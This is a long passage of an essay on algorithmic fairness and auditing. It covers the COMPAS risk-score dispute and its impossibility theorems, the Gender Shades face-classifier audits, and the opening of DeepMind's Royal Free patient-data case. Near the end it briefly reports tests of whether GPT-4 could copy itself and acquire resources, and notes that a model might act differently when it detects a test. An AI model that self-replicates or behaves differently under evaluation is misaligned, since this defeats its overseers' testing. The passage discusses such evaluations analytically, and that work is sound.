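where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. If two loan applicants differ by 0.1, their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points. Among all the systems that obey the rule, a computer can efficiently find the one that costs the company least.

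The similarity measure d has to be chosen, and Dwork and colleagues counted justifying that choice among the hardest parts of their approach. They suggested that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and they wanted it open to public argument. They also explained why deleting race from the data does not prevent discrimination, as in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's mortgage example. They did not think accepting the same proportion of each group was enough either, since a company could meet that target by picking unqualified members of a minority and then point to their poor record.

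In December 2014 Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the paper, and Solon Barocas held a one-day workshop in Montreal at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, they presented it as a response to a White House report of that year, which had warned that automated decisions could discriminate without anyone intending it. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who blogs as mathbabe, described the day in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). When she left her job in 2011 to study these questions, she knew of nobody else studying them.

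One talk at the workshop reported an experiment with fake browser profiles that differed only in gender. Google showed the male profiles far more advertisements connected with jobs paying over $200,000, although the advertisers may have caused the difference. Another team proposed encrypted records that would prove a decision-maker had applied the same algorithm to everyone. David Robinson and Harlan Yu discussed their work with civil rights groups in Washington. The participants concluded that legislators respond to stories about innocent people, and O'Neil wrote that they were now looking for examples.

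### The investigation and Northpointe's reply

ProPublica found several pairs of defendants whose COMPAS scores did not match what they went on to do. In 2014 Brisha Borden, a Black eighteen-year-old in Florida, picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, together worth $80, and dropped them when the child's mother shouted. She had a record of juvenile misdemeanours, and COMPAS rated her risk of reoffending 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, a white man of 41 with convictions for armed robbery, had shoplifted tools worth $86 and was rated 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, while Prater was serving eight years for a warehouse burglary. Any imperfect score will produce pairs like this one, so the case for bias depends on statistics across many defendants.

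Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, founded Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS. Their questionnaire had 137 items, which included whether a parent had ever gone to prison but not the defendant's race. Northpointe, by then trading as equivant, later objected in *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items measure a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score. The company keeps the score's exact formula secret.

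Florida's open-records law allowed the journalists to test the score from outside. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people from the Broward County sheriff and kept the 11,757 people whom the county had scored before trial. They matched people to court records by name and birth date, which produced errors in about 4% of the cases they checked. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missed hearings. According to Northpointe's manual, supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones, so the journalists classed scores of 5 to 10 as "higher risk".

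| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People with two years of follow-up | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Share of the higher-risk group arrested again | 63% | 59% |
| Share of those not arrested again who had a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
| Share of those arrested again who had a low score | 28% | 48% |

A Black defendant who did not reoffend was nearly twice as likely as a white one to have been labelled higher risk. After adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and later arrests, ProPublica still found Black defendants 45% more likely to receive a higher score. The score was also a mediocre predictor overall. It ranked two random defendants correctly 63.6% of the time, below the 70% that Northpointe considered satisfactory as a rule of thumb.

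In *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion. Its main argument was that, as the third row of the table shows, a higher-risk label meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest whatever the defendant's race, so a judge who read the label the same way for everyone would not be misled. The company also complained that the journalists had ignored the groups' different arrest rates and had set the threshold for "higher risk" too low.

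Northpointe's complaint about the cutoff did not help its case. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reported that when only scores of 8 to 10 counted as high risk, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to get such a score. The journalists also made a mistake about arrest rates. Among white defendants, reoffenders were 2.23 times as likely as other people to have a higher score, but among Black defendants they were only 1.61 times as likely. The journalists inferred that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. In their own table, however, 63% of Black defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 59% of white defendants. The ratios measure how much a higher score should raise the estimated chance of reoffending, and that estimate started higher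 for Black defendants because their overall arrest rate was higher.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found a simple identity that connects the two sides' figures:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

All four quantities describe one group of defendants:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a higher-risk label who reoffend.
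- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but had a higher-risk label.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders who had a low-risk label.

The identity follows from counting the non-reoffenders labelled higher-risk in two ways. In a group of N people, they number FPR × (1−p) × N. The reoffenders with the same label number (1−FNR) × p × N, and for every one of them there are (1−PPV)/PPV non-reoffenders with that label, so multiplying these two quantities gives the second count. Setting the two counts equal and dividing by (1−p) × N gives the formula.

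Suppose a risk score is used on two groups of 1,000 people, and half of group A reoffends but only 30% of group B does. In each group, 60% of the people flagged as high risk reoffend (a positive predictive value, or PPV, of 0.6), and the score misses 40% of those who reoffend (a false negative rate, or FNR, of 0.4).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend, labelled higher risk | 300 | 180 |
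| Reoffend, labelled low risk | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Do not reoffend, labelled higher risk | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 ≈ 17% |

The label is equally reliable in both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders, but people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get it in group A as in group B. If the label added twelve months to a sentence, these people would serve an average of 4.8 extra months in group A and about 2.1 in group B. Chouldechova proved that this link between error rates and penalties holds for any policy that gives high scorers one penalty and everyone else a lower one.

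Someone could lower group A's false positive rate to 17% and keep the PPV at 0.6, but the score would then identify only about 129 of the group's 500 reoffenders instead of 300. Alternatively, the label could mean different things in the two groups, which Chouldechova thought might be the best choice in some cases. One way to do this is to set a different cut-off for each race. She tried a version on the Broward data that made the score wrong equally often about both groups, according to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. The PPV stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. However, more Black reoffenders get a low score this way, because matching the white error rates means missing nearly half of them rather than 28%.

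"Mathematically inevitable" is a little too strong for COMPAS itself. If the PPVs match and the base rates differ, some gap in error rates must exist, but the identity does not fix its size. If COMPAS had missed the same share of Black reoffenders as of white ones, with both PPVs unchanged, the Black false positive rate would have been about 33% instead of 45%. The other 12 points or so arose because the same cut-off flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders and, with them, more Black defendants who did not reoffend.

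Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities, without any cut-off. They considered three conditions. Calibration within groups means that, for example, 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 reoffend. Balance for the positive class means that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class means the same for people who do not reoffend. A score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or both groups reoffend at the same rate.

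A few lines of algebra show why. Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x that of other people. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, and calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. Therefore

p = p × y + (1−p) × x, which gives p/(1−p) = x/(1−y).

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so p must be the same too. The only exception is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof doesn't depend on a computer producing the scores, so it also applies to judges and parole boards. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately did not recommend which condition to give up.

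Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2016), a Stanford group that reached the same conclusion, argued that the technical dispute hid an ethical question about what fairness means. Hamilton (2019), a scholar of law and criminology, analysed the language of both sides and treated the choice of which error to count as a rhetorical strategy.

All these results use new arrests to measure reoffending. Chouldechova called this a key limitation, because American police clear only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If they catch offenders of one race more often, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing, which affects every figure in the ProPublica table. Arrest is a proxy for crime, as cost was for need in the care algorithm, but nobody can check this proxy, because there is no record of who committed unsolved crimes.

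### Scores in use

The findings changed little at first. At the end of 2016, Broward County officials told ProPublica that they were still using the scores as before. That year, the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited the controversy but upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing. *Reprogramming Fairness* (Humerick, 2020) reported that, as of April 2020, judges in many US states were using risk tools to help decide the length of sentences. Researchers also continued to test COMPAS with the Broward data. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) compared Hispanic defendants with others and reported evidence of disparate impact on the Hispanic defendants.

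The Broward study did not measure how much a score changes what happens to a defendant, which is a separate matter from its error rates. One Wisconsin case offers some direct evidence. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower, and the prosecution and defence agreed on a year in county jail. After seeing his COMPAS scores, the judge rejected the deal and imposed two years in prison. Brennan testified on appeal that he had not designed the software for sentencing. The judge then cut the term to eighteen months, the sentence he thought he would probably have given without the scores.

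The strongest figures in favour of risk tools come from Virginia, where ProPublica reported that judges using one sent nearly half of nonviolent felony offenders to alternatives to prison in 2014. The state's prison population grew by 5% after 2005, compared with 31% in the previous decade, though other policies may have contributed to these results. Chouldechova did not want courts to abandon these tools, because a large body of research finds them more accurate than professionals' unaided judgement. If a court withdrew a biased score, defendants could be left with a judge whose decisions are less accurate and harder to audit.

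### What moved the people involved

Angwin told ProPublica's *How We Decided to Test Racial Bias in Algorithms* that she had begun with airline prices before turning to criminal justice. She told WNYC Studios' *Criminal Mind Calculator* that risk scores attracted her because an algorithm that helps decide who goes free had the highest stakes of any she knew. She chose Northpointe's score because it was sold nationally. The investigation was also needed because the US Attorney General, Eric Holder, had asked the federal sentencing commission in 2014 to examine whether risk scores were biased, and it had not done so.

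Eric Loomis, whose judge cited his high COMPAS score before sentencing him to more than eight years, argued that its use violated his right to due process. In *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say* (2017), the Wisconsin State Public Defender welcomed the mathematical findings as support for a challenge to COMPAS. Academic lawyers were reacting to the adoption of risk scores, which Mayson described in the Yale Law Journal as rapid over the preceding five years.

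The computer scientists were more often drawn by the puzzle. Kleinberg told ProPublica that his group's first thought was "can we fix it?", and they tried to reduce the false positives before proving that no fix could satisfy everyone. Dwork and her co-authors came partly from research on privacy, and their fairness rule generalises differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits what an analysis can reveal about any one person.

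These histories give little reason to think that the work displaced research on long-run risk. The journalists and defence lawyers would not have done that research anyway. Kleinberg and Dwork had the right skills, but by their own accounts they came from other questions. Whether the work diverted funding is harder to judge. Researchers employed by Microsoft, IBM and universities wrote the 2011 paper, while the survey *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) had funding from the Harvard-MIT Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative. A fund for AI ethics could in principle have supported either kind of research, so by 2018 the two shared at least one possible funder. They may have overlapped more in public attention, since critics of long-run concern, including Kate Crawford, soon cited the COMPAS case.

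### Conflicting objectives in more capable systems

Long-run researchers could take the dispute as a warning about stated objectives. The single instruction "be fair" covered several measurable goals that no score could meet together, and Northpointe had built its score for one of them. A designer who gives a far more capable system a list of human values may likewise find that they conflict. Unless someone then chooses between them, the system's training will determine by default which take priority.

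Eckersley (2019) made an argument of this form in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. He began with proofs in ethics that no formal ranking of outcomes for a population can respect all of people's strong moral intuitions. From these he derived lower bounds on how uncertain a system ought to be about its objective. He concluded that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives, such as medical decision support and autonomous weapons, should not have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense. In his subtitle, he extends this advice to AGI.

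But the likeness to COMPAS is loose. Eckersley relied on theorems about the value of whole populations, which do not follow from Chouldechova's identity or Kleinberg's proof. Those two results concern the arithmetic of error rates in groups with different base rates, and they hold whether or not anyone uses the score. Like the findings about the care algorithm, they have no bearing on whether a system would pursue a badly chosen goal against its designers' wishes. The conflict between the fairness conditions also disappears when prediction is perfect, whereas the danger Bostrom described grows with a system's abilities.

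## Image and face recognition: from Google Photos to Gender Shades

ProPublica could test COMPAS from outside because Florida has an open-records law. No comparable records show how often commercial image software makes mistakes, so outsiders had to test it by collecting photographs and running them through the product. Such a test, which researchers call an audit, compares a system's performance across groups or conditions. The best-known audit of the decade examined software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, but the dispute that followed was mostly about police use of face recognition, which is a different task.

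### The "gorillas" label

On 29 June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a software developer, posted on Twitter that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and removed the label. It also promised "longer-term fixes", according to a Wired article excerpted in Slashdot's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind*.

Wired tested Google Photos in January 2018 with 40,000 images that included many animals. It found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, it could still find baboons, gibbons and marmosets, and it found capuchin monkeys if the search omitted "monkey". Wired also uploaded more than 10,000 pictures from face recognition research. A search for "black man" returned black-and-white photographs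 of men, and "African american" returned a grazing antelope. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had blocked "gorilla" since 2015.

Google Photos' block on gorilla searches was still in place five years later. When The New York Times searched a set of 44 images in May 2023, the app found the cats and kangaroos but not the gorillas, as reported in PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023).

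Blocking the word was crude but not unreasonable. Being unable to search for gorillas was a small inconvenience, while another insulting label could do serious harm, so Google would have needed an extremely low error rate to restore the label safely. But the block also kept outsiders from knowing whether the underlying classifier had improved. A different Google image-labelling service made a similar error in 2020, when it tagged a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer as holding a "gun", according to AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*.

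These incidents showed that such errors happened, but not how often. Measuring an error rate requires a set of correctly labeled photographs that includes enough people from each group.

### A test set of parliamentarians

Joy Buolamwini encountered the problem as a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab while working on Upbeat Walls, an art installation that let people move projected patterns by moving their heads. The commercial face-tracking software did not work reliably on darker-skinned users, so a lighter-skinned member of the team had to demonstrate the piece in public, according to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. She then submitted photographs of herself to several commercial programs. Some found no face, and the others consistently got her sex wrong.

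In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) began by examining the photographs that developers used to measure accuracy. One system was reported to be 97.35% accurate on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of celebrity photographs, but an earlier estimate put that collection at 77.5% male and 83.5% White. Developers had often assembled such collections by running a face detector over a larger pool of pictures, so faces that the detector missed were left out of the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had used country of origin as a proxy for ethnicity when it tested gender classification, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean.

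Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the skin type of people in two more face datasets. In IJB-A, a US government dataset meant to be geographically diverse, 79.6% of the 500 people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. In Adience, a dataset for testing gender and age classification, 86.2% had lighter skin.

They therefore built their own set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic countries (Iceland, Finland and Sweden). All six countries ranked high for the share of women in parliament, and drawing on both regions meant the set included people with very dark and very light skin. Members of parliament are also public figures, and governments post their photographs under permissive licences. Of the people in the set, 44.6% were women and 46.4% had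 darker skin.

The researchers recorded skin type rather than race because people who identify as Black differ widely in skin colour, and racial categories vary between countries and over time. Skin type also affects image quality, since default camera settings tend to expose lighter skin better. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to assess sunburn risk. It runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). Three people, including both authors, labelled the photographs, and a surgical dermatologist decided the final skin types. The researchers grouped types I to III as "lighter" and IV to VI as "darker", so that a one-step labelling error would usually not change a photograph's group. The scale is coarse for this purpose, because three of its six types can apply to people perceived as White.

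The annotators labelled each person's sex based on name, title and appearance. They used only "female" and "male" because the products offered only those two answers, and "Gender Shades" acknowledges that this leaves out transgender identities.

### Error rates by sex and skin type

In April and May 2017 the researchers ran the photographs through gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. They included Megvii's product, Face++, because earlier studies had found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries tended to do better on their own populations.

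| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

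Buolamwini and Gebru define these error rates as one minus the positive predictive value, but the figures are consistent only if they measure the share of each group whose sex the product got wrong. Microsoft's 20.8%, for example, is about 56 of the 271 darker-skinned women.

All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. For women with the darkest skin, type VI, two of the products were wrong 46.5% and 46.8% of the time, which is close to guessing. Skin colour alone does not explain the results, because Face++ made almost no mistakes on darker-skinned men.

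Photo quality was another possible explanation for the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Gender Shades therefore analysed South Africa separately, where the portraits were of comparable resolution and the range of skin types was widest. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. This supports the paper's conclusion that photo quality does not fully explain the gap, but the evidence is limited because the South African set included only about 27 lighter-skinned women. A classifier with a true error rate of 10% would make no mistakes on 27 photographs about 6% of the time.

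The audit measured the gap but did not identify its cause, and none of the companies disclosed its training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might be correlated with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in those data.

### How an average hides a group

A product's overall error rate is a weighted average:

overall error = sum over groups of (group's share of the photographs × group's error rate)

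The table below applies IBM's error rates to the mix of people in each of two test sets. The IJB-A figures are calculated rather than measured, on the assumption that IBM's system would have had the same error rates on those photographs.

| Group | IBM's error rate | Share of the parliament set | Points added to overall error | Share of IJB-A | Points added to overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
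| Darker-skinned women | 34.7% | 21.3% | 7.39 | 4.4% | 1.53 |
| Darker-skinned men | 12.0% | 25.0% | 3.00 | 16.0% | 1.92 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 7.1% | 23.3% | 1.65 | 20.2% | 1.43 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.3% | 30.3% | 0.09 | 59.4% | 0.18 |
| Total | | | 12.1 | | 5.1 |

The same product would be 87.9% accurate on one set and 94.9% on the other, while misclassifying more than a third of darker-skinned women on both. Misclassifying every darker-skinned woman in IJB-A would have added at most 4.4 points to the overall error. A larger test set with the same mix would not fix this. The X-ray networks in the medical studies also scored well because of the composition of their test sets, but the problem there was a misleading cue rather than an under-represented group.

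### The second audit

The researchers sent their paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017 without the product names, and published the names in February 2018. They gave the companies time to respond, as computer security researchers do when they find a flaw in a product.

For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on 21 August 2018 and added two companies. Raji was an undergraduate who had interned at the Media Lab that summer, according to the university news site U of T Engineering.

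| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies from the first audit had released new versions. Their overall error rates also fell, by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, so better results for one group had not required worse results on average. A gender classifier can be accurate for everyone, whereas in the COMPAS dispute over fairness definitions, different base rates forced a choice between kinds of error.

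The contrast with Amazon and Kairos suggests, but does not prove, that naming a company spurred it to act. Nobody had tested either product in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown. The researchers also added the two for specific reasons, Amazon because it sold its software to police and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit.

IBM had begun work on a new model before it received the Gender Shades paper. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of the company's Watson system, told MIT News in February 2018 that his team had been working on the model for eight or nine months and that it "isn't specifically a response to her paper". He added that IBM had taken up Buolamwini's questions and tested the model on her benchmark. Both IBM and Microsoft cited the audit when they announced their updates. The audit probably sped up the improvements and directed them towards the groups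 with the most errors, even if some of the work would have happened anyway.

Some of the measured gain may also be specific to the benchmark. The researchers had not given the photographs to any company, but the paper contained enough detail for a company to rebuild the set. A product tuned to those photographs might do less well on others.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon Web Services (AWS) answered the second audit with *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, by Matt Wood, a general manager there. He objected that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as sex, but had drawn conclusions about facial recognition, which matches faces to establish who someone is. In Amazon's product, Rekognition, these were separate features with different technology and training data. ITIF, a Washington technology policy institute,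 made the same complaint about the newspapers in its *Note to Press* (2019). The distinction is sound, and an error rate for one task does not transfer to the other.

Wood also noted that the audit had used a version of Rekognition from before a November update, and that he did not know what confidence threshold the researchers had applied. Amazon recommended that police act only on matches with at least 99% confidence. The threshold can make a large difference. The second audit measured an error rate of 17.0% for IBM on darker-skinned women, while IBM reported 3.46% on its own version of the test because it counted only answers above 99% confidence. But people whose photographs fall below the threshold get no answer, and in the first audit IBM's confidence scores were lowest for darker-skinned women.

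Wood's account of Amazon's own tests omitted important results. The company classified more than 12,000 photographs of people from six ethnic groups and found "no significant difference" in accuracy, but Wood gave no error rates and did not separate women from men within each group. In a recognition test at a 99% confidence threshold, Amazon compared parliamentary photographs with a million other images and found no false matches, but Wood did not report how many correct matches the software missed.

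Buolamwini replied that companies should check for bias in every system that analyses faces, and that even accurate recognition can serve mass surveillance. Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* reported that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used Rekognition, said it did not use a threshold. This weakened Amazon's point about thresholds.

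In spring 2019, 26 researchers called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. They included Yoshua Bengio and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*. In their letter, quoted in VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis*, they warned of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's answer more than it deserves.

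### Tests of recognition itself

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union tested Rekognition's face matching by comparing members of Congress with 25,000 police photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 of the members. GeekWire reported that Wood criticised the test for accepting matches at 80% confidence.

NIST published much stronger evidence in December 2019, from a study of 189 algorithms covering most of the industry. In one-to-one matching, software decides whether two photographs show the same person, and a false positive is a match between two different people. False positive rates for Asian and African American faces were 10 to 100 times higher than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. African American women often had the highest rates. Algorithms from Asian developers tended to have a much smaller gap between Asian and white faces, or none, so training data is probably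 part of the explanation.

The study showed that unequal accuracy was common in face recognition and not only in gender classification, which the two audits could not have shown. It did not settle the argument about Rekognition, because Amazon had not submitted the system to NIST. Wood had explained that Rekognition could not run outside the company's own cloud.

Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told a US House committee that police in South Wales had reported a false positive rate of 91% between May 2017 and March 2018. This means that about nine in ten alerts named the wrong person, not that the software flagged most passers-by. Hardly anyone in a crowd is on a watch list, so even if the software wrongly flags very few people, false matches can outnumber correct ones.

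### Why companies stopped selling to police

In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer, IBM left the face recognition market. Within days, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, and it later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft promised not to sell face recognition to American police until Congress passed a law on it.

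The protests best explain the timing of these decisions. The audits alone do not explain them, since Microsoft and IBM had known about the first audit for two and a half years and had kept selling recognition software. Microsoft had already fixed most of the problem that audit measured, and Amazon had rejected the second audit outright. Besides the protests, Amazon had faced pressure since 2018 from civil rights groups, shareholders and its own employees over its sales to police, and San Francisco had banned city agencies from using face recognition in May 2019.

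The audits gave these campaigns evidence that was easy to cite. Shareholders used Gender Shades in a letter to Amazon, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. Without the audits, the protests might still have led companies to withdraw, but it would have been harder to connect a general demand about policing with a particular product. There is therefore good evidence that the audits influenced product updates and public argument, but much weaker evidence that they influenced the companies' decisions to withdraw in 2020.

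The audits also had an unwanted effect. IBM responded to criticism of narrow datasets by publishing a million faces from Flickr photographs without asking the people in them. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) warned that audits can harm the groups they are meant to protect, particularly when they involve sensitive data such as faces.

### Accuracy and law since 2020

Accuracy has continued to improve. In NIST's later tests, the best algorithms missed the right person in well under 1% of searches with good police portraits. Pictures from security cameras are harder to match, and officers may treat a weak match as an identification. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 after software matched his old driving licence photograph to a blurred image of a shoplifter. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone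 based on a face recognition result alone.

American law remains a patchwork of state and city rules, and the bills introduced in Congress in 2019 and 2020 lapsed without a vote on passage. The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since February 2025 it has banned companies from building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras, and police from using face recognition to identify people in public in real time, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks. Both bans address the surveillance that worried Buolamwini, and neither depends on a system's error rate, which her audit measured.

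### Motives and money

Buolamwini's motives were partly personal and partly academic. In her testimony she described how face software had failed to detect her until she put on a white mask, and she asked Congress for a moratorium on police use. She wrote on her website, Poet of Code, that she had wanted a master's thesis that might "create a new field of inquiry". Neither motive suggests that she would otherwise have worked on superintelligence.

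There is no sign that Gebru or Raji gave up long-run safety research for this work, though they are harder cases because their machine learning skills suited both fields. Gebru already worked on computer vision, and Raji did her part as a summer intern.

The audits were also cheap, requiring only about 1,270 public photographs, access to a few commercial products, and the time of a handful of people. Gender Shades thanks the dermatologist but names no funder. By the time it was published, its co-author Gebru worked for Microsoft Research, and Microsoft was one of the companies the audit criticised. Foundations later gave grants to the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, but that money did not pay for the original work.

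If this research competed with work on long-run risk for anything, it was most likely public attention. Buolamwini counted press coverage in more than 40 countries, and a hearing in Congress takes up a committee's limited time. But the hearing at which she testified was about civil rights and a technology that police were already using. If the committee had dropped the subject, it would more probably have taken up another dispute about policing or privacy than the control of future AI.

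### From face audits to general-purpose models

Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, define an AI audit broadly as an evaluation of a system against specific criteria, with findings and recommendations. A company can audit its own product, hire a contractor, or be audited by outsiders with whom it has no contract. Gender Shades was an audit of the last kind, which used the products as any paying developer could and needed no permission to publish. Some governments have since made audits compulsory. New York City, for example, has required employers to obtain independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023.

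The method reached general-purpose models partly through the same people. In 2019 Gebru, Raji and other researchers proposed "model cards", short documents in which developers report a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups, including combinations such as darker-skinned women. OpenAI credited model cards as an inspiration for the much longer "system card" it published with its language model GPT-4 in 2023. The system card covered biased and harmful answers and described tests by the Alignment Research Center, an organisation founded to work on long-run risk. The center examined whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. Self-copying and acquiring resources are close to the intermediate goals that Bostrom expected a superintelligence to have.

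Here, near-term work supplied a format that long-run researchers then used. Software engineers and security specialists were another source, since they had tested products by attacking them for decades.

Testing for dangerous abilities is also harder than testing a gender classifier. Every photograph in the parliament set had a known answer, so a low error rate was evidence that the classifier worked well on photographs of that kind. If testers fail to get a model to copy itself, the model may be unable to do so, or they may not have found the right instructions. A capable model might also behave differently when it detects a test, which was not a concern with software that labelled faces. Outsiders can test a model before its release only if the developer gives them access, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru tested products that were already on sale and needed no special access.

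## DeepMind's hospital data and the ethics bodies that companies set up

Lack of access was also a problem in a dispute about DeepMind, because outsiders could not see what the company did with hospital records or what its ethics board discussed. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. In a 2011 interview, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Concern about long-run risk at DeepMind therefore predated the company's first large public controversy, which was over an app for kidney patients.

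### A reported condition of the sale

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 profile in The Economist's magazine 1843 by Hal Hodson, who had earlier revealed the extent of DeepMind's hospital data. According to 9to5Google's summary of the profile, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind might create. Hodson's source was a person familiar with the transaction, and neither company has published the contract.

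In January 2017 The Guardian reported that it had asked about the board several times since the sale and had received one answer on the record. That answer came a year earlier from Hassabis, who said that the board had met but that its discussions were confidential. The board was reportedly set up to deal with long-run risk, and there is no public evidence that it ever considered the hospital app.

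### The Royal Free agreement

In July 2015 doctors at the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs three hospitals, approached DeepMind about developing software. The trust signed an eight-page agreement with Google that September and gave DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients.

According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (2024), the records contained an electronic message for each event in a hospital visit, such as an admission or a test result, and some messages included notes typed by staff. The data went back five years and also covered people whose family doctors had merely sent a blood sample to the trust's laboratories. *Private by default*, a 2025 article on the law of patient data, recounts Hodson's report in New Scientist that the records would reveal HIV infections, drug overdoses and abortions. Nobody asked the patients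 for consent or told them about the transfer.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2015 | The trust and Google UK sign the agreement |
| October or November 2015 | The first records reach DeepMind (sources differ on the date) |
| 24 February 2016 | DeepMind announces the app without mentioning how much data it holds |
| 29 April 2016 | New Scientist reveals the extent of the data |
| 30 August 2016 | The app joins the official register of medical devices |
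| 10 November 2016 | Longer and stricter contracts replace the agreement |
| February 2017 | Hospital staff start using the app in routine care |
| November 2019 | The trust stops using it to detect kidney injury |
| January 2023 | The trust stops using it altogether |

The app, Streams, warned doctors and nurses by phone when a patient might have acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function linked to 40,000 deaths a year in Britain. It did not use machine learning. It relied on a formula that the NHS had already told hospitals to adopt, based on creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood:

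ratio = latest creatinine result ÷ the patient's usual level

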